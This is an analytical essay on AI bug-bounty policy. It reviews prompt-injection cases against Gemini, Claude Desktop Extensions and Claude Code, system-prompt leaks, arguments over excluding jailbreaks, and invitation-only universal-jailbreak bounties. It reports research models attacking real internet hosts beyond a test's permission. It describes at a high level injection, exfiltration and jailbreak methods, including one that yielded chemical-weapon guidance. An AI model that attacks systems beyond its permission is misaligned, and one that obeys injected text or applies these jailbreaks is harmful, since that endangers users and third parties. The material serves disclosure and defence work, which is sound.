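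TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that FireTail researcher Viktor Markopoulos considered the risk serious because Gemini works inside Google's email and office applications, where a false summary could support a phishing attack. BGR reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same technique, but DeepSeek and Grok did not.

Google's decision fits its reward categories, since no data leaves the account unless the user acts on the false summary. Google's view that responsibility falls on the user, as TechRadar reports it, is harder to defend. People can learn to distrust a suspicious email, but here they can't see the suspicious part, and the summary comes from Google's own assistant.

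Google acted on another Gemini injection, which Tenable (2025) reported on 4 April 2025. It could send a user's location and saved personal information to an outside site. Google withdrew the vulnerable version of the model and said the report had prompted further work on its defences. An outsider supplied the text in both cases, but the attack Tenable reported itself took data from the victim.

Anthropic and the security company LayerX had a dispute about permission involving Claude Desktop Extensions, which are add-ons that let Claude work with files and programs on a user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published in February 2026, describes how text in a calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and gave the flaw the maximum severity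 score of 10.0.

Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model". In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, a spokesperson said the attack requires the victim to have deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without asking for approval. Anthropic advised users to be as careful with these tools as with any other third-party software.

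LayerX replied, in effect, that the user had never agreed to this combination. Someone may let Claude read a calendar and, separately, run programs, without wanting calendar entries to determine which programs run. This is a good argument, and Anthropic's comparison with third-party software doesn't fully answer it. That comparison fits a malicious extension, but here the extensions worked as designed and the hostile text came from elsewhere. LayerX's score is less convincing, because LayerX scored its own finding. The attack also depended on the user's earlier choices and required the user to ask Claude to deal with recent calendar events.

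Anthropic counts bypassing the approval prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent, as a vulnerability, which helps explain the decision. If a user has already waived approval, there is no prompt to bypass. Such a rule gives the least protection to people who let an agent work alone, which is when an injection can do the most damage.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger raised a similar problem in 2026. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he took control of the agent by having it summarise a web page, and that the attack matters more in Auto Mode, where Claude Code chooses its own tools. He advises running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access. Anthropic had not publicly addressed his finding when the article appeared.

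On 25 October 2025, Rehberger reported through HackerOne that an attacker could make Claude send a user's private data to the attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model-safety issue, he writes in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. It reversed that mistaken decision on 30 October, after public discussion, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*.

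Anthropic then confirmed that data-exfiltration flaws like this one were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup". Its documentation had already warned of the risk and told users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Whoever triaged the report may have assumed that Anthropic had accepted the risk because it was already known, or may have categorized the report based on the model's misbehavior. A published rule is of limited use if triage staff apply the wrong category, and a less prominent researcher might not have got the decision reversed.

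### Hard cases

A user who injects instructions into only his own session usually earns no bounty if the result is just a strange or forbidden answer, because nobody else has lost anything. That changes if he gets something he had no right to. For example, a customer who persuades a shop's support bot to reveal another customer's order has crossed the same boundary as someone who changes the order number in a web address, even though he typed every word himself. OpenAI directs reports to its security bounty if they involve access to data or features beyond a user's permissions.

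A leaked system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, is harder to classify. The person who extracts it is usually a user in their own session, and any harm falls on the operator. That harm may be only embarrassment, or it may be serious if the prompt contains a password. Google's 2023 criteria distinguished leaks by whether they exposed sensitive information. OpenAI has a category for its own proprietary information, but its announcement does not mention system prompts.

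A researcher named Russell reported a leaked Copilot system prompt to Microsoft, which declined the report. According to TecnetOne, the two disagree because Microsoft recognises a vulnerability only when someone clearly violates a security boundary, while Russell sees a security concern whenever users can push the AI beyond its intended limits. Microsoft's definition seems better for a prompt that contains only instructions about tone and subject matter. TecnetOne warns businesses never to rely on prompts as a defence, and an operator who follows that advice has little to lose from a leak.

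When an outsider hides instructions in a shared document, the victim may have agreed to receive that document. In 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in one document in a shared Google Drive folder. When a user asked Gemini to summarise a different document, Gemini followed the hidden instructions, SC Media reports. The researchers used this only for a prank, pointing the user to a Rick Astley song. According to HiddenLayer, Google decided not to track the injections as security issues and marked the ticket "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

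Sharing a folder lets other people add text to it but doesn't authorise them to control a colleague's assistant. The document therefore resembles the email in case C in both source and permission, so whether it counts as a security flaw depends on the harm. Under the October 2025 rules, Google would probably still reject the prank, but it might well pay if the document made Gemini send the victim's files to an outsider.

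A malicious tool description creates a similar problem when a user installs a tool. Tools that connect to a model through MCP come with descriptions, which the model reads to learn what each tool does. An attacker could publish a weather tool whose description also tells the agent to forward the user's files. Because the user chose to install the tool, a developer might argue, as Anthropic did about extensions, that people must be careful about what they install. But someone who installs a weather tool has agreed to receive forecasts, not to give it control over other tools.

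OpenAI's rules favour the finder here. According to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, they cover tricking, misconfiguring or bypassing MCP connections when this leads to real harm, such as unauthorised access to data or actions under someone else's account. Researchers must also obey the terms of any third party whose tool they test. OpenAI could make its agent ignore injected instructions, but if someone else hosts the tool, only that host can remove it.

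The three questions work least well when an agent does harm without an attacker. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic had such incidents with Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Anthropic staff had told the models they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. The models treated all the addresses they could reach as part of the test and used basic hacking techniques against them.

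Nobody supplied hostile text, but the models had no permission to attack systems outside the test. The configuration error was a conventional security flaw that engineers could correct. The models' behaviour is harder to classify. A bounty hunter could not have tested for it in the same conditions, because Anthropic was running these models internally without the classifiers and live monitoring it uses in its public products.

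OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty can cover harm without an attacker in products that the public can use, through its category for other harmful actions by agents. A researcher might qualify by showing that an agent deletes a customer's files when asked to tidy a folder. The same report would fit Google's AI programme poorly, since SecurityWeek describes that programme's categories as kinds of attack.

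## Arguments for and against excluding jailbreaks

In rules and announcements since 2023, OpenAI and Google have between them made six arguments for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak is not a bug that anyone can fix directly, retraining a model is too slow for a bounty, the supply of jailbreaks may be endless, their results vary too much to check, they affect only the user's own session, and the answers they produce are usually available elsewhere. The companies did not present these as a set, and the argument about varying results combines several remarks by Google with a common worry about the number of reports.

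A reason for refusing to pay is not always a reason for refusing to listen, so each argument needs testing against both decisions.

### Whether developers can fix a jailbreak

OpenAI's explanation for excluding jailbreaks, published on its bounty page, has not changed since 2023. OpenAI says jailbreaks are not individual bugs it can fix directly, because model-safety issues often need "substantial research and a broader approach".

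The premise about fixing jailbreaks was more accurate in 2023 than it is now. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarizes two years of testing, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report links recent progress to extra layers of safeguards and to companies' efforts to find and quickly repair universal jailbreaks. A developer can retrain one of those layers, a safety classifier, against a reported technique without changing the main model, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

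Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes how his team at AISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its classifiers. The team found attacks, reported them and helped the companies fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, claim more broadly that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. All three find jailbreaks professionally, which gives them relevant experience but also an interest in having developers take such reports seriously.

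There is less evidence that the repairs last. In 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from testing how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Davies says his team has responded with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress.

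Fixing a jailbreak can also make a chatbot refuse harmless requests. If a chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests a day and a retrained classifier wrongly blocks one more in every thousand, users get 10,000 extra refusals a day. A company might accept this to stop case B, where one prompt unlocks detailed harmful help across many questions, but not to stop a trick that yields one mildly forbidden answer. Leaving the second jailbreak unfixed would be reasonable, but the company can make that choice only if it knows about both.

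OpenAI's premise is most convincing for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI points out that the developer cannot patch a model it no longer hosts, while users can cheaply remove its refusal training and disable other safeguards. A report may help the developer improve the next release, but not the copies people already have.

### Slow retraining and feedback buttons

Google's argument for excluding jailbreaks starts with how long they take to fix. In October 2025, it said that reports sent through its in-product feedback tools would let its safety teams diagnose the problem and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training", according to *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* (2025). In its announcement, quoted by SecurityWeek, Google said that a reward programme is meant to provide timely rewards. Jailbreaks fit that aim badly if fixing them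 requires slow retraining.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixing jailbreaks has to be slow. They say some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even when a fix takes months, a company could pay the bounty as soon as its staff had confirmed that the jailbreak worked and was serious.

The feedback tools are another problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that users can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but does not guarantee that it will act on a submission. Neither tool has a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak.

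Google's staff might still find the prompt in the conversation, since in-product reports should include the context. But they may not be able to judge how serious the problem is from the prompt alone. In case B, they would see one harmful answer and might not realise that the same prompt works on a hundred other questions.

For case A, where a user gets a chatbot to be rude, a feedback button is probably the best tool, because many people can flag bad answers with little effort and nobody needs a personal reply. Google's argument is a good reason to have the button, but a weak reason to make it the only way to report a universal jailbreak. In December 2024, Google still encouraged people to send detailed reports to its Bug Hunters programme first and described the feedback buttons as an additional route for researchers and journalists. That advice was about vulnerabilities in general, not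 jailbreaks.

### An endless supply

The same December 2024 post contains Google's fullest explanation of the exclusion. Google wrote that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that mitigating them all may be completely infeasible. On this view, paying for one jailbreak gains a company very little. Google also found it hard to decide when two jailbreaks were the same, which matters because it pays only the first person to report a flaw.

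However, the number of prompts is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Gleave leads, broke known jailbreaks into their components, built a toolkit to recombine them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weakest models, counting an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. But all the weaknesses belonged to known classes of attack that already had defences, so a developer could stop many of these prompts with far fewer repairs.

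A company could therefore handle duplicates by paying for each new weakness instead of each new prompt, and counting two reports as duplicates if one repair stops both. This would take longer than identifying duplicates of most software bugs, since staff might have to make the repair before they knew whether it stops both. But Anthropic already reserves the right to do something similar with reports about Claude Code's permission prompt.

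Even if the supply of jailbreaks is endless, it also matters how hard the next one is to find. AISI measures this difficulty by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which Davies calls a "pretty rough metric". FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one with its toolkit.

| Source | Model | Type of request | Effort needed to find a universal jailbreak |
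|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Earlier of two models released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Later of the two models | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Davies, December 2025 | A single model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| Davies, December 2025 | The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
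| The Decoder, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | All the domains tested | $58 |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | High-risk misuse | Under $300 |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | High-risk misuse | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

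People often cite AISI's first two figures, which show a roughly 40-fold increase in effort, as evidence of progress, but they come from only two models. An attack that was already public worked on the earlier model, whereas the experts had to invent a new one for the later model. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

The increase seems to come from investment rather than from models becoming more intelligent. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Companies have concentrated on biology, which would explain why Davies's team could break the same model in ten minutes on other subjects. The six hours for GPT-5.5 may mean that companies have since extended serious protection to cyberattacks, though comparing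 different models can't establish that.

The best-protected models may still be unsafe. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate applies only to attackers who use its toolkit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests, has helped with cyberattacks after a universal jailbreak.

Google's argument is therefore strongest for the models that are easiest to jailbreak. If $58 of automated attempts can produce a universal jailbreak, an open bounty would mostly pay people to run scripts that the developer could run itself. Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer to this situation than its main rivals. Where experts need hours to find a jailbreak, reports will be rarer and the developer is more likely to learn something from each one.

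### Varying results and the burden on triage

Companies have to verify a jailbreak before paying a bounty for it, but one that works for the finder may fail when staff try it. Google mentions several causes besides the randomness in a model's answers. Closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and a problem can disappear and return as Google changes a model's training. Attacks that take several turns of conversation are even harder to reproduce. Supporters of exclusion argue that if a company offered money to everyone, its staff would spend their time retrying prompts that had never worked.

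An unreliable jailbreak can still be dangerous, because the user can try again. If a prompt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. Someone who wants only one answer would need ten attempts on average.

However, the independence assumption may be wrong. A 10 per cent success rate could instead mean that the prompt always works on one question in ten and never on the rest, in which case repeating a failed question would achieve nothing. A finder should therefore report the success rate for each question as well as the average.

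Retrying also becomes less effective when the user needs many answers. If a task requires ten, with up to 20 attempts at each, the chance of getting them all is 0.88^10, or about 27 per cent. With up to 44 attempts at each, it rises to about 91 per cent, but by then the user may have sent hundreds of suspicious requests from one account, which monitoring is much more likely to catch than a single successful prompt.

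Triage staff can reproduce a jailbreak that works only 10 per cent of the time, because a script can make the 29 attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed. Judging the model's answer is harder. AISI cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request doesn't show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it. Checking a biological protocol takes a specialist, and a company would not want a specialist to spend a day on every screenshot it receives.

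A company can limit this work by setting a clear test for accepting reports, as OpenAI did for prompt injection with its 50 per cent rule. It might require a jailbreak to work on most questions in a fixed set, as in FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes a simpler test from Anthropic, whose public form for universal jailbreaks gave a specific question about biological weapons that the jailbreak had to get the model to answer. People could still submit false claims, but staff would know what to rerun.

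It is uncertain how many bad reports an open bounty would attract. In the first year of its AI rewards programme, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led to a product change, a rate similar to that of its other bounties. This is some reason to think AI reports need not be unusually poor. But the programme excluded jailbreaks, which amateurs can attempt much more easily than the theft of training data. Google later stopped taking some open-source reports because of automated submissions, which makes the fear of a flood of bad reports more credible.

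### Harm outside the user's session

If a vulnerability has to cross a security boundary, a jailbreak in the user's own session is not a vulnerability. Google makes only the more cautious argument that the impact of such a jailbreak is hard to assess.

A jailbreak may put people outside the user's session at risk, even though the jailbreak itself usually stays within it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks for troubleshooting weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. They also cite the use of jailbreaks by Russian cybercriminals. These accounts don't establish how much the jailbreaks helped, but they show why counting affected users is the wrong way to measure the harm, since a bomb can injure people who have never used a chatbot.

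Google acknowledged in the same post that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". Its abuse programme rewards reports of ways to post fake Google Maps reviews, which someone can do without breaking into an account. So the lack of a breached account can't by itself explain why Google treats jailbreaks differently.

Evaluators can also assess the harm a jailbreak could do. AISI compares a jailbroken model's answers with those of a similarly capable model that has no safeguards, and the answers it gets with its universal jailbreaks are nearly as accurate. Some companies have begun to rate jailbreaks by capability gain, which is how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools. Both methods require knowledge of the subject, such as chemistry or computer security, but neither requires a victim who uses the product.

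A more modest version of the argument for exclusion works better. A company can reasonably keep jailbreaks out of its security bounty and give them to a specialist team, because staff who investigate stolen data may know nothing about pathogens, and the evidence in a jailbreak report may itself be dangerous to circulate. This leaves open whether the specialist team should pay for reports.

### Answers available elsewhere

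Google's (2023) and OpenAI's rules both exclude harmful answers whose content is already easy to find. The reasoning is that a flaw matters only if it gives an attacker something new, and most jailbreaks produce information that a determined person could find anyway.

This is true of many jailbreaks, particularly the ones people post to show that a chatbot can swear or explain how to pick a lock. The argument is less convincing for tasks where the difficulty lies in choosing and combining information. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Those who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet.

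Odds 4.7 times as high mean a smaller increase in probability. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34 per cent of the AI group would have. The participants also wrote protocols but did not carry them out, although AISI has tested some AI-generated protocols in a laboratory. The experiment measured the value of AI models, not of jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak that gives answers almost as accurate as those of an unprotected model could restore much of the advantage that the safeguards were supposed to remove.

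A person whom Claude refuses can also turn to another AI model, such as Grok, and FAR.AI's figures suggest that this would be cheap. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that everyone's security depends heavily on the least secure advanced model available. A developer might argue that paying to strengthen the best-protected model achieves little when attackers can use the worst-protected one. This argument is less persuasive because models differ in capability, and it would let each developer use another's weak safeguards as a reason not to improve its own.

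Open-weight models strengthen the argument over time. In December 2025, AISI put the gap between them and the leading closed models at four to eight months, citing outside data. A capability that only one protected model has today may therefore soon be available in a model with no working safeguards. AISI responds that strong defences can still give governments and companies time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer".

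Google's criterion is best applied to individual reports, because whether a jailbreak's output was already available depends on the subject, the model and the date. Someone has to look at the output and check. A company that refuses all jailbreaks for this reason is assuming, without checking, that their output was already available.

### Refusing payment and refusing reports

The strongest argument for paying nothing for most jailbreaks is their volume. Narrow jailbreaks are numerous and often easy to find, so promising to reward each one would take a great deal of staff time and might barely improve the product. There is also good reason to pay nothing for a jailbreak that yields only information anyone can find with a search. There is similarly good reason when the jailbreak affects an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't fix their copies.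 The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session supports only a separate budget and separate rules.

These reasons apply poorly to a new universal jailbreak that took an expert hours to find and gives serious help with a dangerous task. The developers seem to recognise this, because they pay privately for some such jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each one as early as August 2024, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The offer suggests that Anthropic thought jailbreak reports could help it improve its safeguards. In December 2024, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and find ways to classify their impact and identify duplicates. It therefore regarded at least two of its objections as problems that research might solve.

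None of the six arguments would justify having no reporting channel. A developer would have to show that it could learn nothing useful from the reports, or that handling them would take more resources than the reports could be worth. The argument about a flood of automated submissions comes closest, but a company could respond by accepting only universal jailbreaks that pass a published test. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all ask people to send reports, and none of them claims that the reports are useless.

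Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a developer can accept reports without paying for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and may publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. A reporting address is much less useful if nobody answers it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, but received only an automated reply. His email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

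Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence. A developer that acknowledges a dangerous jailbreak creates a record that someone harmed later could use to argue that the company knew about the risk and was negligent. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill that would have limited that liability. OpenAI later retreated from that position. This doesn't show that any company has ignored a report for legal reasons. If one did, it would be acting to protect itself, and none of the six public arguments would justify that.

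Refusing to pay also carries a risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. A reward gives the finder another buyer, but it also encourages more people to look for dangerous techniques, and some of them may not keep their findings secret. A company can reduce that danger by paying only for serious jailbreaks and choosing who may look for them.

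## Invitation-only bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic has offered selected outsiders money for universal jailbreaks since August 2024, and OpenAI since July 2025. Under their 2026 terms, both companies vet applicants, make them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and give them a fixed list of harmful questions. A participant earns the full reward by finding one technique that gets the model to answer every question. The finder in case B, whose prompt unlocks detailed harmful help across many questions, could earn tens of thousands of dollars, but only if a company first accepts the finder and the prompt works on the subject that company has chosen.

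### How the companies test a jailbreak

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic would call a jailbreak universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Staff must still decide whether an answer is detailed enough to be dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this. A model without safeguards first answers each question, and Anthropic turns its answers into a checklist of key points. A language model then counts how many of those points a jailbroken answer contains. An answer passes if it gets at least half the unprotected model's average score, and the reward depends on how many answers pass.

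Anthropic made the programme invitation-only to refine its processes and give participants timely feedback. It said it planned to open the programme more widely. By March 2026 the programme had become permanent, but people still had to apply.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Most of Anthropic's rounds have tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers trained from a "constitution", a written list of rules for what the model may and may not discuss. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes many harmless and harmful requests and answers to match the rules, then varies them, for instance by translating them or imitating known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples, so it can respond to a new danger by changing the rules and generating more.

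The original design used two classifiers. One screened the user's request. The other could stop an answer partway through, and had to screen it as the model wrote it because users see the text in real time.

### The first test

For the first test of these classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants. A Claude model scored most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic chose those with the highest scores. Of those invited, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They spent two months trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten CBRN questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but caution that this may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own estimates.

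None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, and only nine had passing answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached only six by combining reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, because it rewarded partial success. The total included almost $3,000 for survey responses.

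One report seemed to contain answers to every question, but Anthropic did not count it as a failure of the classifiers because it found that a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text) after the classifier flagged an answer. This makes sense if the purpose was to measure the classifiers, but a real attacker could also have used the error.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it impractical to release. Anthropic later built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The low jailbreak success rate that Kumari reported comes from testing this later version with 10,000 automatically generated prompts, not from months of attempts by people.

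### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break the classifiers. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and they saw whether each answer passed an automated grader. Two days into the challenge, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions.

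Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, partly because the second required feeding the model parts of an answer. It decided the other two did not meet its definition, but paid all four a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says participants' varied techniques revealed unusual cases for Anthropic to re-examine. HackerOne hosts these bounties, so it has an interest in presenting them as useful.

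The public found a universal jailbreak in a week, whereas the vetted group had found none in two months. The public had several advantages, however, so this doesn't show that an open contest works better. They got much more feedback from the grader than the vetted group had, who could usually resubmit a report only once. They also got more than a real attacker would, since an attacker might have to follow a model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found.

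### Later rounds and the rules of 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 and invited researchers to test unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That round ended on 18 May, and on 22 May Anthropic moved participants to a programme for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports bounty results for four successive classifier systems. Each test used eight CBRN questions, and the maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. The paper does not name the rounds, but the oldest system protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results probably include the May round. In the table below, high-risk jailbreaks got passing answers to at least six questions, and universal jailbreaks to all eight.

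| System | Model protected | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The finders estimated that the four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, and that the one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

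Attacks on the oldest system led Anthropic to redesign it. Some attacks disguised an answer so well that the classifier reading it could not recognise the content without also seeing the request. Anthropic therefore built the exchange classifier, which reads both together. It later reduced the computation needed by running a lighter check on every conversation and passing only suspicious ones to the main classifier. The production system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary queries. This is good evidence that a developer can use jailbreaks to make lasting improvements without blocking many harmless requests.

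The fall from four universal jailbreaks to none is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the oldest system received more than three times as many queries as the production system. If participants had found universal jailbreaks at the same rate per query in both tests, they would have found an average of 1.1 in the production system and had a 32 per cent chance of finding none. The high-risk jailbreaks are more informative, because at the old rate participants would have found an average of 3.7 and had only a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Both calculations assume that every query had an equal chance of success, which is unlikely, especially because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between rounds.

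The bounty for the two-stage system shows more directly that a bounty can miss a universal jailbreak. Participants found none, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguised answers. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent, and the other reduced it to 49 per cent. Anthropic can't rely on this effect, since its size differed considerably between the two attacks and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks that reduce a model's accuracy only slightly.

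Under rules published on 16 March 2026, Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and the questions now cover only biology. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest, most advanced model with its current classifiers. Anthropic also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

### What an unbroken test can show

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran an external bounty in which participants spent more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also said the US government, AISI and other outside testers had found none in thousands of hours of work on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. By contrast, AISI had reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

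Such a result suggests that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but not that none exist. If testers would find one every 1,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour test would still find none about 37 per cent of the time. If they would find one every 10,000 hours, the same test would find none about 90 per cent of the time. A single test that finds no universal jailbreak therefore can't reliably distinguish a fairly good defence from a very good one.

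The result also doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, three days after Fable 5's release the US government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers had bypassed major chatbots' filters within five turns of conversation to obtain information about biological weapons, with success rates of up to 88 per cent. A chatbot could fail Cisco's test and still withstand a bounty that requires detailed answers to a whole set of questions.

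In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Willison (2025) criticised Anthropic for asking participants to find a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a technique that worked on only some questions would still show worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial successes and publish their number, but its headline result depends on the stricter definition. In later rounds, it also paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions.

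Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because, they argue, someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. If a jailbreak has a 60 per cent chance of giving a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6 per cent. But an attacker may already know some of the steps, find others elsewhere or manage with a partial answer. The argument therefore supports paying more for universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that partial ones are harmless.

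Bounty participants differ from real attackers in ways that could make a test too hard or too easy for a system to pass. They are allowed to keep trying, they get more feedback than an attacker would, and in some rounds they receive a description of the system. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants could stop once the answers they obtained contained half the detail of an unprotected model's, and that they might have found more powerful attacks with larger incentives.

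### OpenAI's bio bounties

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) announced a similar test for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI invited researchers from a vetted list and considered other applicants, who had to provide a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Testing began on 29 July 2025.

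OpenAI also ran a bounty on biological risks for GPT-5. *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes a company statement that mentions the campaign but not its reward or results.

Applications for the GPT-5.5 round opened on 23 April 2026 and closed on 22 June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the round covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's programming agent. The reward was again $25,000, but there were only five questions, and the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. A prompt that failed in Codex Desktop might still have worked where OpenAI used GPT-5.5 with different safeguards.

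On 9 July 2026, OpenAI turned this round into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 or its successor, GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. OpenAI said it would tell participants about future changes in scope, so the public may not always know which model the programme covers.

The July announcement does not report whether anyone won the earlier GPT-5.5 reward. Without knowing how many people took part, how long they spent and what they found, outsiders can't tell from the larger reward whether OpenAI's defences have improved. Anthropic's published results are selective too, but they include failures and enough detail for others to question its conclusions.

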